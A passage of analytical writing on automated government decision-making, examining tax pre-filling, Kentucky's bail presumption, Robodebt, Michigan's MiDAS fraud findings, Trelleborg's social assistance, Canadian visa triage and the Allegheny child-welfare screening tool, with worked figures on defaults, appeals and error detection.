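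The average of 0.68 is a poor guide to what officials will do, because it comes from people who decided once, and mostly for themselves. Officials decide about other people hundreds of times a month, and they have habits and supervisors.

### Pre-filled tax returns

Tax offices in Norway, Denmark and Finland fill in most of a person's tax return with figures that employers, banks and other bodies have to report. The taxpayer can read the return online and correct it until a deadline in spring. If she does nothing, the figures stand. Sweden's tax agency also fills in returns, but taxpayers have to approve them, so on the four-level scale the Swedish return is a recommendation, made to the taxpayer instead of an official.

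This works well for wages and interest. The taxpayer can see each figure and who reported it, compare it with a payslip or bank statement, and correct it in minutes. If her wage is listed as 480,000 kroner when she earned 408,000, the error is easy to notice and raises her tax substantially, so few people will leave such an error uncorrected.

A taxpayer's silence is weaker evidence that a return is correct when the error is an omission. Suppose a Norwegian nurse could deduct 12,000 kroner for travel to work, but nobody reports her journeys to the tax office. The return contains no wrong figure for her to notice. If she leaves it unchanged, she pays 22 percent tax on the 12,000 kroner and loses 2,640 kroner. People who read the return carefully and know the deductions avoid this loss, so it tends to fall on those who find tax letters hard to follow. Taxpayers have a duty to report errors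 in their favour but no incentive to do so, so the office has to rely on employers' reports and its own checks to find them.

### Kentucky's presumption for judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides the terms on which the defendant may leave jail before trial. One common term is money bail, a sum the defendant has to post. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis traces Kentucky's use of risk algorithms in these decisions to 1976. The version the state introduced in March 2011 was a checklist. A court officer answered questions about things like missed court dates and pending cases, and added up the points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail, the officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

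On 8 June 2011 a new state law set a presumption that low- and moderate-risk defendants would go free without money bail. It set no presumption for high-risk defendants. A judge had to give a reason to depart from the presumption, but saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough. Because no defendant left jail without a ruling, the presumption was closer to a recommendation than to a default.

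*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this reform to separate the effect of a presumption from the effect of the risk score behind it. Offices usually introduce the two together, but Kentucky kept the same risk formula from March 2011 to June 2013 and added the presumption partway through. Of the roughly 131,000 cases studied from that period, nine in ten had low or moderate risk. Before the reform, however, judges had waived money bail in only 32 percent of all cases. A cutoff of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. Legislators set it at 14, which was a decision to make bail more lenient rather than a finding about risk.

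Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which the presumption covered, with high-risk cases, before and after the law. The share of decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, in the low- and moderate-risk cases and did not rise similarly in the high-risk cases.

Albright then looked only at defendants close to a boundary between risk levels. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are nearly alike, but the judge is told that one is "moderate" risk and the other "high", and after June 2011 the presumption applied to only one of them.

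| Boundary | Gap in decisions without money bail before the law | Gap after the law | What differs across the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14 points | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | The risk label, more earlier felony convictions at 14 and, after the law, the presumption |
| 5 and 6 points | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | The risk label only |

The gap between 13 and 14 points grew by 6.2 percentage points. Some of that growth may not be due to the presumption, because the law also required judges to hear the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. At the lower boundary, where only the label changes, the gap before the law was about 80 percent of the gap afterwards. This suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After a correction for the remaining cases, the presumption raised the share of decisions without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage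 points. That is an increase of 30 to 40 percent, since judges set no money bail for only 16 percent of defendants with 14 points.

Albright's explanation is that the presumption protects judges from blame. In this model, a judge who releases a defendant without money bail risks criticism *c* if that person reoffends or misses court, which happens with probability *m*. A judge who sets money bail bears a cost *k* if the defendant stays in jail, which happens with probability *h*. The judge therefore sets money bail when

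*h·k* < *m·c*.

Suppose *h* is 0.5, *k* is 1 and *c* is 10. The judge sets money bail for everyone whose risk *m* is above 5 percent. If a release that follows the law attracts only half as much criticism, *c* falls to 5 and the cut-off rises to 10 percent. Defendants whose risk is between 5 and 10 percent now go free without paying, even though the judge has learned nothing new about any defendant.

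This explanation fits one group of cases particularly well. When the charge was minor and the defendant had no risk factors, judges hardly needed a label to know that the risk was low. Decisions without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. In her latest summary, Albright speaks more broadly of a change in the cost of certain decisions. That wording is safer because nobody measured blame. Some judges may have thought they ought to follow the legislature, and comparing cases can't separate that motive from a wish to avoid blame.

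Judges still had a great deal of effective authority under the presumption. Even after the increase from 31 to 46 percent, they set money bail in more than half of the cases where the law favoured leniency. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the median judge overruled the presumption about two-thirds of the time. By the conversion formula above, the increase is a *d* of about 0.31, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Part of the difference is expected, because Kentucky's judges had previously chosen freely rather than under the opposite default.

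Judges also changed the terms of bail more than they changed who stayed in jail. Release before trial rose only from 63 to 67 percent, according to the American Constitution Society. Defendants who can pay bail are released either way, so waiving it frees only those who can't pay. Stevenson (2018) studied more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* and found that the effects faded as judges returned to their old habits, while missed court dates and crime before trial increased. According to The Intercept (2020), release without bail initially rose 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016.

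Albright found that judges set aside the presumption more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same calculated risk. Judges had to give a reason for doing so, but it could be as short as two words, which seems too little to prevent such a disparity.

### Robodebt

In Australia, the burden fell on the people who received welfare payments. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the government used an automated procedure, later known as Robodebt, to look for payments that had been too high. The judge who approved the latest compensation settlement, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, describes how it worked:

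1. The welfare department took a person's income from the tax office and spread it evenly over a period.
2. It compared this assumed fortnightly income with the income that the person had reported at the time.
3. If the comparison pointed to an overpayment, the person had to explain the difference.
4. If she did not explain it sufficiently, the department determined that she owed a debt.
5. The department collected the debt, if necessary by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

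Spreading the income evenly caused the basic error. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, or 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, receives benefit for the other 13 and truthfully reports no income. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150.

| For each fortnight on benefit | With her actual income | With averaged income |
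|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $13,000 ÷ 26 = $500 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | 0.5 × ($500 − $150) = $175 |
| Benefit she should have received | $550 | $375 |
| Supposed debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $2,275 |

She received the right amount but now faces a demand for $2,275. The department's figures from the tax office are all correct, so rechecking the annual total would not reveal the mistake. She has to prove when she earned the money, using payslips or bank statements from a job that may have ended years ago. If she has lost them, or never sees the letter, the demand stands just as if she had admitted the debt.

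The letters did not make the task easier. *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) describes printouts of debt calculations that were full of acronyms and designed for data-entry staff rather than the people who had to answer them. Australian tribunals later corrected only 0.05 percent of the Robodebt errors. In Sweden's student welfare programme, by contrast, case officers explained differences in income and let people correct wrong information immediately.

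The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each. It recovered about $751 million from around 381,000 (88 percent) of them. It is hard to tell from this how many accepted the debt, because the department could deduct money from a benefit or tax refund without the person doing anything.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, reported in July 2023. Passages Beach quotes from its report show that the legal problem was known before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the social services department pointed out that the law required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation, and the social services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed that the departments should work on it. By early March, the cabinet proposal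 said no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would not change. The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. It then kept the scheme running despite legal advice and repeated tribunal decisions against averaging.

The scheme relied on dividing by 26, which anyone can do by hand, rather than on sophisticated technology. The harm came from combining a bad estimate with a rule that turned it into a debt unless the person disproved it. If the department had used the same estimate to choose cases and then asked employers for the dates of payment, most of the errors would have taken up some staff time. Instead, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026) reports that people went without food and some took their own lives, and puts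 the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

The government has settled twice. In 2021 it agreed to pay $112 million and, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, promised not to pursue certain invalid debts and accepted court declarations that some decisions had been invalid. Documents uncovered by the Royal Commission then supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. On 23 June 2026 the court set aside the first settlement and approved a second one of up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier payment. Of this, $475 million is for compensation (less a $35 million commission for the company that funded the case), up to $60 million is for administration and up to $13.5 million is for legal costs. People who repaid money can choose a fixed payment of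 $1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments from mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

The compensation scheme also works by default, and victims who don't respond again lose money. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) required people to register by 6 March 2026 or lose their claim. The court later allowed registrations up to 15 May. About 125,000 of the 433,000 people registered, or about 29 percent, and some of them may not qualify. Automatically paying $1,750 to all 381,000 people who lost money would have cost about $667 million, more than the whole compensation fund. But the government holds the records of who repaid what, so smaller automatic payments seem feasible. Under the approved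 terms, any leftover compensation money goes back to the government.

### When a default does little harm

Norwegian taxpayers and Australians on benefits both received figures from a public office and a deadline for correcting them. The taxpayers could check the figures against records they already had and correct them in minutes. The Australians were given an average income that matched no payslip, and correcting it could mean reconstructing their income from years before. A taxpayer who missed a deduction usually lost a modest sum, while many of the Australians lived on the payments that the government was reducing. The Australians were also more likely to have moved, fallen ill or lost their papers, and the circumstances that had brought them onto benefits made it harder to object.

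The rent-support office can do all of this differently without changing what its software proposes. It can write "We counted €4,100 from your employer in March as ordinary pay" to the tenant with severance pay, instead of "Your income exceeds the limit", which gives her nothing to check. She can then see the mistake, and if she can simply reply "that was severance", she probably will. The office can then ask the employer to confirm it instead of making her find the document. It can also phone tenants who have not replied, starting with those whose letters were returned undelivered.

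It still has to choose what happens to those who never answer. Let *q* be the share of silent tenants whose support really should end. Ending a payment wrongly does harm *H*, and continuing it wrongly costs the city *W*. Ending the payments of silent tenants does less damage than continuing them only if

*q* > *H* / (*H* + *W*).

If a wrongly stopped payment costs a tenant €680 in arrears, fees and borrowing, and a wrongly continued one costs the city €120 that it can't recover, *q* has to exceed 85 percent for stopping payments to be defensible on average. In the earlier example, the software was right in 80 percent of cases. When objecting was difficult, that share was the same among tenants who stayed silent, so the city should keep paying them until an official has looked at the claim. When objecting was easy, the share rose to 95 percent and stopping the payments became defensible on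 average, although one in twenty silent tenants would still lose money they were entitled to.

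## Automate: decisions reviewed only on appeal

Once the office automates the decision, a refusal is already binding when the tenant receives the letter, whereas under a default she could still stop it before it took effect.

Large agencies make many of their simpler decisions this way. In the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), 13 agencies reported 148 million decisions for 2019, of which 121 million (82 percent) were fully automated and another 16 million were partly automated. The practice dates from the 1970s, and none of the agencies used AI for it. Newer figures are less exact. *New Canada Immigration AI Strategy 2026*, from the trade site Immigration News Canada, reports that automation has assessed more than 7 million Canadian immigration applications since 2017, but "assessed" may include applications that software only sorted.

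The Swedish auditors examined parental benefit, income tax and learner's permits. People got their decisions faster, and administrative costs fell for all three, although the auditors could trace the saving to automation only for parental benefit. Every case went through the same automatic checks, which made treatment more uniform. But the agencies rarely checked whether the automated decisions were correct, so they had little basis for estimating how many of the 121 million were wrong. An error rate of 1 percent would mean 1.2 million wrong decisions a year.

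### Where the human judgement went

Suppose that the rent-support office automates all five steps, and that the tenant with severance pay applies in April.

| Stage | What happens to her claim | What people decided beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Application, 8 April | The software accepts the form because every field is full | Which fields the form has; none asks about one-off payments |
| Records | It finds her in the tax register and copies her pay | How closely names and addresses must agree to count as a match |
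| Eligibility and amount | It averages her pay over three months, finds it above the limit and sets her support at zero | The income limit, the three months, and the definition of "income" as everything an employer reports |
| Notice, 9 April | It sends a refusal, which binds her at once | The standard reason, "income above limit" |
| Appeal, until 9 May | If she appeals, an official opens her file for the first time | The deadline and the form for appeals |

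People exercise judgement at every stage, but until the appeal they judge claims in general rather than the individual case. The period over which income is averaged can decide the outcome. A claimant who usually earns €1,400 a month but received €4,100 in March has an average income of €2,300 from January to March and €1,625 over the twelve months to March. If the limit is €1,800, she fails on the three-month average and qualifies on the twelve-month one. Neither period is obviously wrong, since a shorter one picks up a real change in income sooner. Somebody chose the three-month period, perhaps years ago, without knowing about her case.

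The Swedish agencies said that translating legislation into code was critical to correct decisions. *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), describes how the department does this work. Officers write some rules, and machine learning finds others in past applications. Lawyers, policy specialists, migration officers and data analysts then review them. The rules get more expert attention than a single file would, but the reviewers can consider only the circumstances they think of.

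The Swedish town of Trelleborg used a simpler method. A manager there told researchers that the town had filmed a caseworker at her computer and programmed the software from the film. A film shows which figures a caseworker copies and where she puts them, but not what would have made her stop and phone the applicant.

Full automation leaves no place for some judgements, such as whether a claimant's hardship is exceptional. The office must either send those claims to an official or stop applying the hardship rule. German law allows fully automated decisions only where officials have no discretion, so an office there must make that choice openly.

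### How few errors an appeal reaches

In an invented example, the office refuses 3,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly. If 8 percent of the wrongly refused tenants appeal, officials review 24 of the errors. If 75 percent of those tenants win, the office corrects 18 errors and the other 282 stand. The office would record that it overturned 0.6 percent of its refusals, although 10 percent were wrong.

In general, if a share *w* of refusals is wrong, a share *q* of the people concerned appeal and a share *v* of them win, then

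overturned share of refusals = *w·q·v* = 0.10 × 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.006.

The office observes only the product and can't calculate *w* from it. A better office, with an error rate of 1 percent and an appeal process so easy that 80 percent of the wrongly refused use it, would also overturn 0.6 percent. An office can also appear to improve by making appeals harder. If the first office makes its appeal form longer and *q* drops from 8 to 4 percent, the overturned share halves.

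The success rate of appeals is no better a guide. If 2 percent of the 2,700 rightly refused tenants also appeal and all 54 lose, 18 of 78 appeals succeed, or 23 percent. Neither that figure, which a critic might quote, nor the 0.6 percent that the office might quote is close to the share of refusals that were wrong.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Real numbers for this formula are usually unavailable because nobody rechecks the decisions that people didn't appeal. Michigan is an exception. Its unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and decided cases dating back to 2007.

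Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The legislature took $10 million from the fund that held this money to help balance the state budget.

In a first review, the state rechecked 22,427 of the findings and found 20,965 of them wrong, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). A congressman then pressed the state to look at the rest. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for every fraud penalty from the period that nobody had appealed:

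| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

About 7 percent of the fraud cases from the same period, 4,955 in total, were settled on appeal. Even if every appeal had removed a wrong finding, they would have corrected only about a tenth of the errors.

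People who appealed had a very good chance of winning. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the state auditor's finding that appeals confirmed fraud in only 8 percent of cases. The weak point was *q*, because the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. Those who did appeal faced a long wait, since the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. In FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), someone who travelled to the hearings says people took time off work and brought documents, then learned on arrival that their case was over.

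Little of this is unique to Michigan. In Sweden, where automated decisions have been routine for decades, Södertörn University's *More public-sector decisions are being made by AI* (2023) reports that people are generally not aware of their rights. People who don't know they have a right to appeal are unlikely to use it, even if they have a strong case.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The computer was often right about the overpayment but wrong about intent, which wage records do not show. Other findings came from spreading wages evenly over time, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), linked 72 percent of reversals to averaged quarterly wages, but it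 covered only part of the cases that staff had handled.

Investigators may have reduced errors, but the table doesn't establish that they halved the error rate. The agency did not assign cases to them at random, so the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. An error rate of 44 percent after a human check is also still very high. Investigators seem either to have found it hard to set aside the computer's fraud findings or to have lacked the facts to do so.

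Compensation took much longer than the refunds. The agency refunded $20.8 million after the 2017 review, but people who wanted damages first had to establish that they could sue the state. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that they could. The court held for the first time that people can claim damages when the state violates their constitutional right to due process and state law offers no other remedy. The ruling allowed about 40,000 people to seek damages.

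The state then settled for $20 million. The settlement covered only people the state had forced to pay, or whose tax refunds it had seized, without giving them a chance to present their side, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that lawyers received 9,989 submissions and that just over 3,000 people were due to be paid. The court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings.

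### Social assistance in Trelleborg

MiDAS accused people of fraud, which depends on what they meant to do. Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000, automated a decision with more arithmetic in it. It was the first Swedish municipality to automate decisions on social assistance, the last-resort support for people who can't cover their living costs. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, traced an application through the process:

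1. The applicant logs in with an electronic identity and enters her household's income, rent and other costs. At first she needed no proof, but the town asked about one applicant in ten for documents. Since May 2019, new applicants have had to attach some.
2. She picks a time, usually the next day, to meet a caseworker. They discuss how she could find work and agree on a plan of activities.
3. The software logs into the case system as a caseworker would, copies her details and compares them with national records of other benefits.
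4. It checks that she has an active plan, applies the rules and grants the application in full, in part or not at all.
5. She learns the outcome by text message and email. If she appeals, a caseworker reviews the decision.

According to the town's own reports, the software handled 85 percent of online applications at least partly and 30 percent entirely. So even here a person was involved in most decisions. Every applicant also met a caseworker, though not necessarily one who could change the amount.

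Staff were largely content. They told the researchers they had more time for difficult cases and for helping people find work, and they felt relieved of some responsibility for decisions. One caseworker valued being able to follow the rules without facing disappointed or threatening applicants. The researchers conclude that the change improved how staff use their discretion.

That conclusion rests on 11 interviews with politicians, managers and caseworkers. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen interviewed no applicants, and they say they did not examine whether the decisions were fair and lawful. Trelleborg also reported that more people were supporting themselves and that it spent less on assistance. Better help with finding work could explain this, and so could a system that discourages people from applying.

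Software rarely misapplies a rule, and may well do so less often than a tired official. But the refusal of the tenant with severance pay follows the rules exactly and is still wrong, because the rule's definition of income doesn't fit her. One of the town's reports overlooks this second kind of mistake when it calls the software's decisions "correct because they are based on the rules".

Help desk staff print the decision for people who want to appeal and explain how an appeal works, but they don't write the appeal because they fear blame if it fails. An applicant who struggles with written Swedish may therefore know that she can appeal and still not manage to do so.

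Trelleborg found approvals easier to automate than refusals. A manager explained that a refusal can have many reasons, that the town has to justify each one, and that the software might partly refuse an application it should have granted. Caseworkers therefore kept handling the complicated refusals.

### Automating only the favourable answer

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) allows its software to approve applications but never to refuse them or recommend refusal, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. The department began using statistical models to sort online visitor-visa applications from China and India in 2018, and extended this to all other countries in 2022.

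The software first picks out routine applications. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. Routine applicants automatically pass the eligibility test. An officer then checks for security and criminal concerns and makes the final decision. An officer fully reviews all other applications, and the department says it still approves most of them.

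An officer can overturn the automatic pass before anyone receives a visa, so the pass is a default on the four-level scale. Two other schemes, the electronic travel authorisation and an emergency travel scheme for Ukrainians, are automated. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists both as schemes in which software can make the entire favourable decision.

The case for this one-way design is strong because nobody loses a visa without a human decision, and the software's mistakes about eligibility favour the applicant. The department has to find those mistakes itself, and says it routinely compares the software's results with full human reviews. This is better than the position in Michigan, where the people who had to pay for the errors were also the best placed to find them.

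Automation puts the applicants it doesn't pass at a disadvantage. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a visa and 2,000 of them don't qualify. If the software passes 5,000 qualified applicants, officers review the other 5,000, including all 2,000 who don't qualify. The share of applications that officers should refuse rises from 20 to 40 percent, even though the applicants are the same. Officers who spend their days on these applications may start to expect a reason to refuse.

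The department tries to reduce this risk. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found in the department's official impact assessment that officers don't see the sorting rules or the software's analysis. The department also teaches officers that the lack of an automatic pass is no reason to refuse. Hiding the analysis helps, but an officer who receives a file with the eligibility question still open can tell that the software did not settle it.

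In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary-residence application. She believes that a high-risk flag makes them look for reasons to refuse. The department says officers assess every application fairly and consistently. No independent review has settled the question for visitor visas.

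There is better evidence on waiting times, though from a different programme with the same design, for people in Canada who want permanent residence with a spouse or partner. Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) compared applications that passed eligibility automatically with those that officers assessed:

| | Automatic pass | Officer's assessment |
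|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | 7.7 months | 9.5 months |
| Applications finalised | 67% | 51% |
| Applications still waiting | 33% | 49% |

If the averages cover only finished applications, the real gap is probably wider than 1.8 months, because more of the applications sent to officers were still undecided. The software sent nearly all Haitian applicants to officers, and they waited twice as long for a decision. Indian and South Korean applicants passed automatically more often and waited less than average.

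Some of this difference is legitimate. Documents from certain countries take longer to verify, and the department says an officer has to look closely at custody when children are involved. But it had not measured how much of the delay came from these complications. It had promised to spend the time saved on routine cases on the other cases, but the auditors found that it had neither moved enough staff nor checked whether waiting times fell for everyone.

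In IRCC's *Examine Differential Outcomes in Processing Times* (2023), the department replied that its tools do not directly lengthen anyone's wait, since they neither put applications on hold nor give routine ones priority. Even if they do neither, the tools can lengthen some waits indirectly. Suppose that 1,000 couples apply, half of them with routine files, and that the department finalises 600 applications a year. Without the software, it might finalise 300 from each half. If the software gets routine files ready sooner, officers who need to meet the target may finalise 400 of those and 200 of the others. The chance of an answer within the year would then drop from 60 to 40 percent for a couple with an unusual file. According to the auditors, the department knew that something like this was happening as it tried to meet higher admission targets.

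A one-way design also doesn't remove old patterns of refusal, because some of the sorting rules come from machine learning on past decisions. If officers used to refuse applicants from one country more often than the files justified, the software will classify fewer applications from that country as routine. It won't refuse any of them, but it will send more of them to the slow queue.

The sorting is fully automated, since an application joins a queue as soon as the software classifies it. Yameena Ansari, another lawyer whom New Canadian Media interviewed, says that applicants have no formal way to challenge the classification and rarely learn how their file moved through the system. Refused applicants get written reasons and can ask for reconsideration or go to court, but applicants who are still waiting have no refusal to challenge.

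Das and colleagues read Reddit posts by visa applicants. People compared waiting times and guessed at how much money they needed in the bank. One pregnant woman was trying to bring her parents over before the birth, after an earlier refusal. The official assessment rates the system's impact as moderate, and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". That rating suits a tool that never refuses anyone, but it is less apt if a delay means a grandparent arrives after the due date. However, the posts can't show that sorting caused any particular delay, and only about 5 percent of them were about visitor visas.

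### Safeguards that don't wait for an appeal

The simplest remedy is to recheck a random sample of decisions. If officials recheck 300 of the 3,000 refusals in the earlier example, they should find about 30 errors and can estimate that between 7 and 13 percent of all refusals are wrong, which replaces the misleading figure of 0.6 percent. At half an hour each, the rechecks take 150 hours, and they correct more mistakes than the appeals did. The office needs a separate sample to find wrong approvals.

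What reviewers check in a sample matters as much as the sample's size. Trelleborg checked whether one applicant in ten had told the truth about their income and expenses. Those checks were less suited to finding a bad rule. The tenant's March payslip would match the tax register, so the check would confirm the refusal. To find a bad rule, someone has to decide the claim afresh from the law and the evidence, without starting from the software's definition of income.

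Because a fixed rule repeats its mistakes, one successful appeal can expose a whole group of them, but somebody has to win first. Each wrongly refused tenant has a 6 percent chance of appealing and winning (0.08 × 0.75). If *n* tenants suffer from the same faulty rule and act independently, the chance that at least one of them wins is

1 − 0.94ⁿ.

With 50 tenants, the chance that at least one wins an appeal is 95 percent. The office will almost certainly learn of the fault, but if it corrects only the decisions that are successfully appealed, only about three of the 50 will get their money. If it instead searches for every refusal that depended on the same definition, it can correct all 50 after one successful appeal. The method works less well for rare faults. When a rule harms only five people, the chance that any of them wins is 27 percent, so random checks and appeals may both miss it.

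To search for similar cases, an agency needs records showing which rule produced each decision. The Swedish National Audit Office found that agencies sometimes lacked clear, readable documentation of their automated decisions. Without it, an agency may know that a rule was wrong but be unable to identify the people it affected.

An office can also pause a decision's effects while someone challenges it. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency delays collection on fraud findings while an appeal is pending, and in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) it undertook to keep doing so. This spares people from paying a debt they may not owe, but only if they appeal, and in the invented example 276 of the 300 wrongly refused tenants never do.

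A pause works for debts and for support that is about to end, but it doesn't help a new applicant, who has no payments to continue. To help her, the rent-support office would have to pay her provisionally. If all 78 tenants who appeal receive €300 a month for three months, the office pays out €70,200. The 60 who lose, six of them wrongly, would then owe €54,000 between them. Deciding appeals within one month would cut that debt to €18,000.

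## Why one system can sit at several levels

Canada's visa software passes some applicants automatically and leaves the rest to officers, so no single level describes it. Røhl found that such mixtures are common. At least five things can cause them. A system may do different jobs at different steps, or a score may send cases down different procedures. Officials may have time to check only part of the output, and managers may change the settings. One system may also select which cases the next one handles.

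### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports that a child may be in danger, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse. About four in five reports concern something else, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and the county may dismiss those.

Screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. It is a statistical model that draws on county records, including jail, probation and earlier child-welfare files. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works. Each child gets a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering 5 percent of the children in the data behind the model. The second version, which replaced the first in late 2018, estimates the chance that a court will order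 the child's removal from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The developers dropped that prediction partly because it was high for families in custody disputes, where people keep calling about the same issue.

The tool is used in only one step, the screening of reports. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), investigators never see the score, so it can't sway their findings or their advice on removing a child. But they visit only the families whose reports the screeners passed on, so the tool still helps determine whom they investigate.

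Within that one step, the tool's authority depends on the score and on the children's ages. The county has written two protocols for this:

| Type of report | Rule in 2019 | Rule in 2024 | Share of reports in 2019 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Score of 18 or more and a child aged 16 or younger: investigate | Score of 18 or more and a child younger than 16: investigate | 24% | Default |
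| Low risk | Score below 11 and every child at least 12: dismiss | Score of 12 or less and every child at least 7: dismiss | 4% | Default |
| All others | The screener sees the score and decides | The same | 72% | Inform |

Only 15 percent of children should score 18 or more, since 18, 19 and 20 are three of the twenty possible scores. The high-risk group is larger, probably because a report's score is the highest of any child on it, so a family with four children has four chances to cross the threshold.

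A screener also learns less from the tool when she handles a high-risk report. For most reports, she sees a numerical score on a bar that runs from green to red. Above the threshold, she sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a score, so she can't tell a family just above the threshold from one with the highest score.

The county describes investigation as the default for these reports. The software preselects that answer, and only a supervisor can override it, in writing. If someone still has to submit the preselected answer, the default is strictly speaking a recommendation, like Kentucky's bail presumption. The first version labelled such reports "mandatory". That was misleading, because staff sent 61 percent of them for investigation between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny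 Family Screening Tool* (2019).

### What screeners did when the score was wrong

In the first version, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen showed scores that differed from those the model should have produced. The fault created a test that no ethics board would have allowed. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made up to December 2017. They left out reports the county was legally required to investigate and reports about families already under investigation.

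| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Would have qualified for the "mandatory" label, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Qualified for the label, after the tool's introduction | 71% |
| Showed the label, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Showed the label wrongly | 57% |

Screeners and their supervisors dismissed 43 percent of the reports with a wrong label, compared with 34 percent of all reports with the label. So they didn't follow the label blindly, but more than half of the wrongly labelled reports still led to an investigation. The study can't establish how many of those families the county would have investigated anyway.

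Screeners were better at noticing danger that the score understated. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they referred to investigators almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. Among the families they visited, investigators opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 percent of the second. Investigators did not see the score, so this is some evidence that the screeners had picked out families who needed help.

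The circumstances favoured the screeners. Most displayed scores were correct or close to correct. Screeners could still open the underlying records, which often contained the information that the faulty queries had missed. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Ten years after its introduction, many screeners have probably never worked without it, and they may not be as good at spotting a wrong score.

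### What has happened to the tool since

The county still uses the tool and has had it evaluated several times. *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) summarises a study in which Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University compared reports from 2015 and 2016 with reports from October 2019 to March 2021. The chance of an investigation rose by two percentage points overall, but fell for children with low scores and rose substantially for those with high scores.

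The share of investigated children for whom the county opened a case fell by 20 percent. It also fell by 18.4 percent for reports of abuse, where the tool plays no part, so most of the drop probably comes from other changes in the county's practice rather than from the tool sending investigators to the wrong families.

The county also concludes that the tool has reduced racial disparities. In the Stanford study, the gap between Black and white children's chances of investigation narrowed by 32 percent, but the change was not statistically significant. A second study, using a different method, found a statistically significant reduction of 46 percent. Together, the studies make it unlikely that the tool has widened the gap in investigations, which was many critics' main fear. But the later period in the Stanford study includes the first year of the pandemic, and a smaller gap doesn't show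 that investigators visited the right families.

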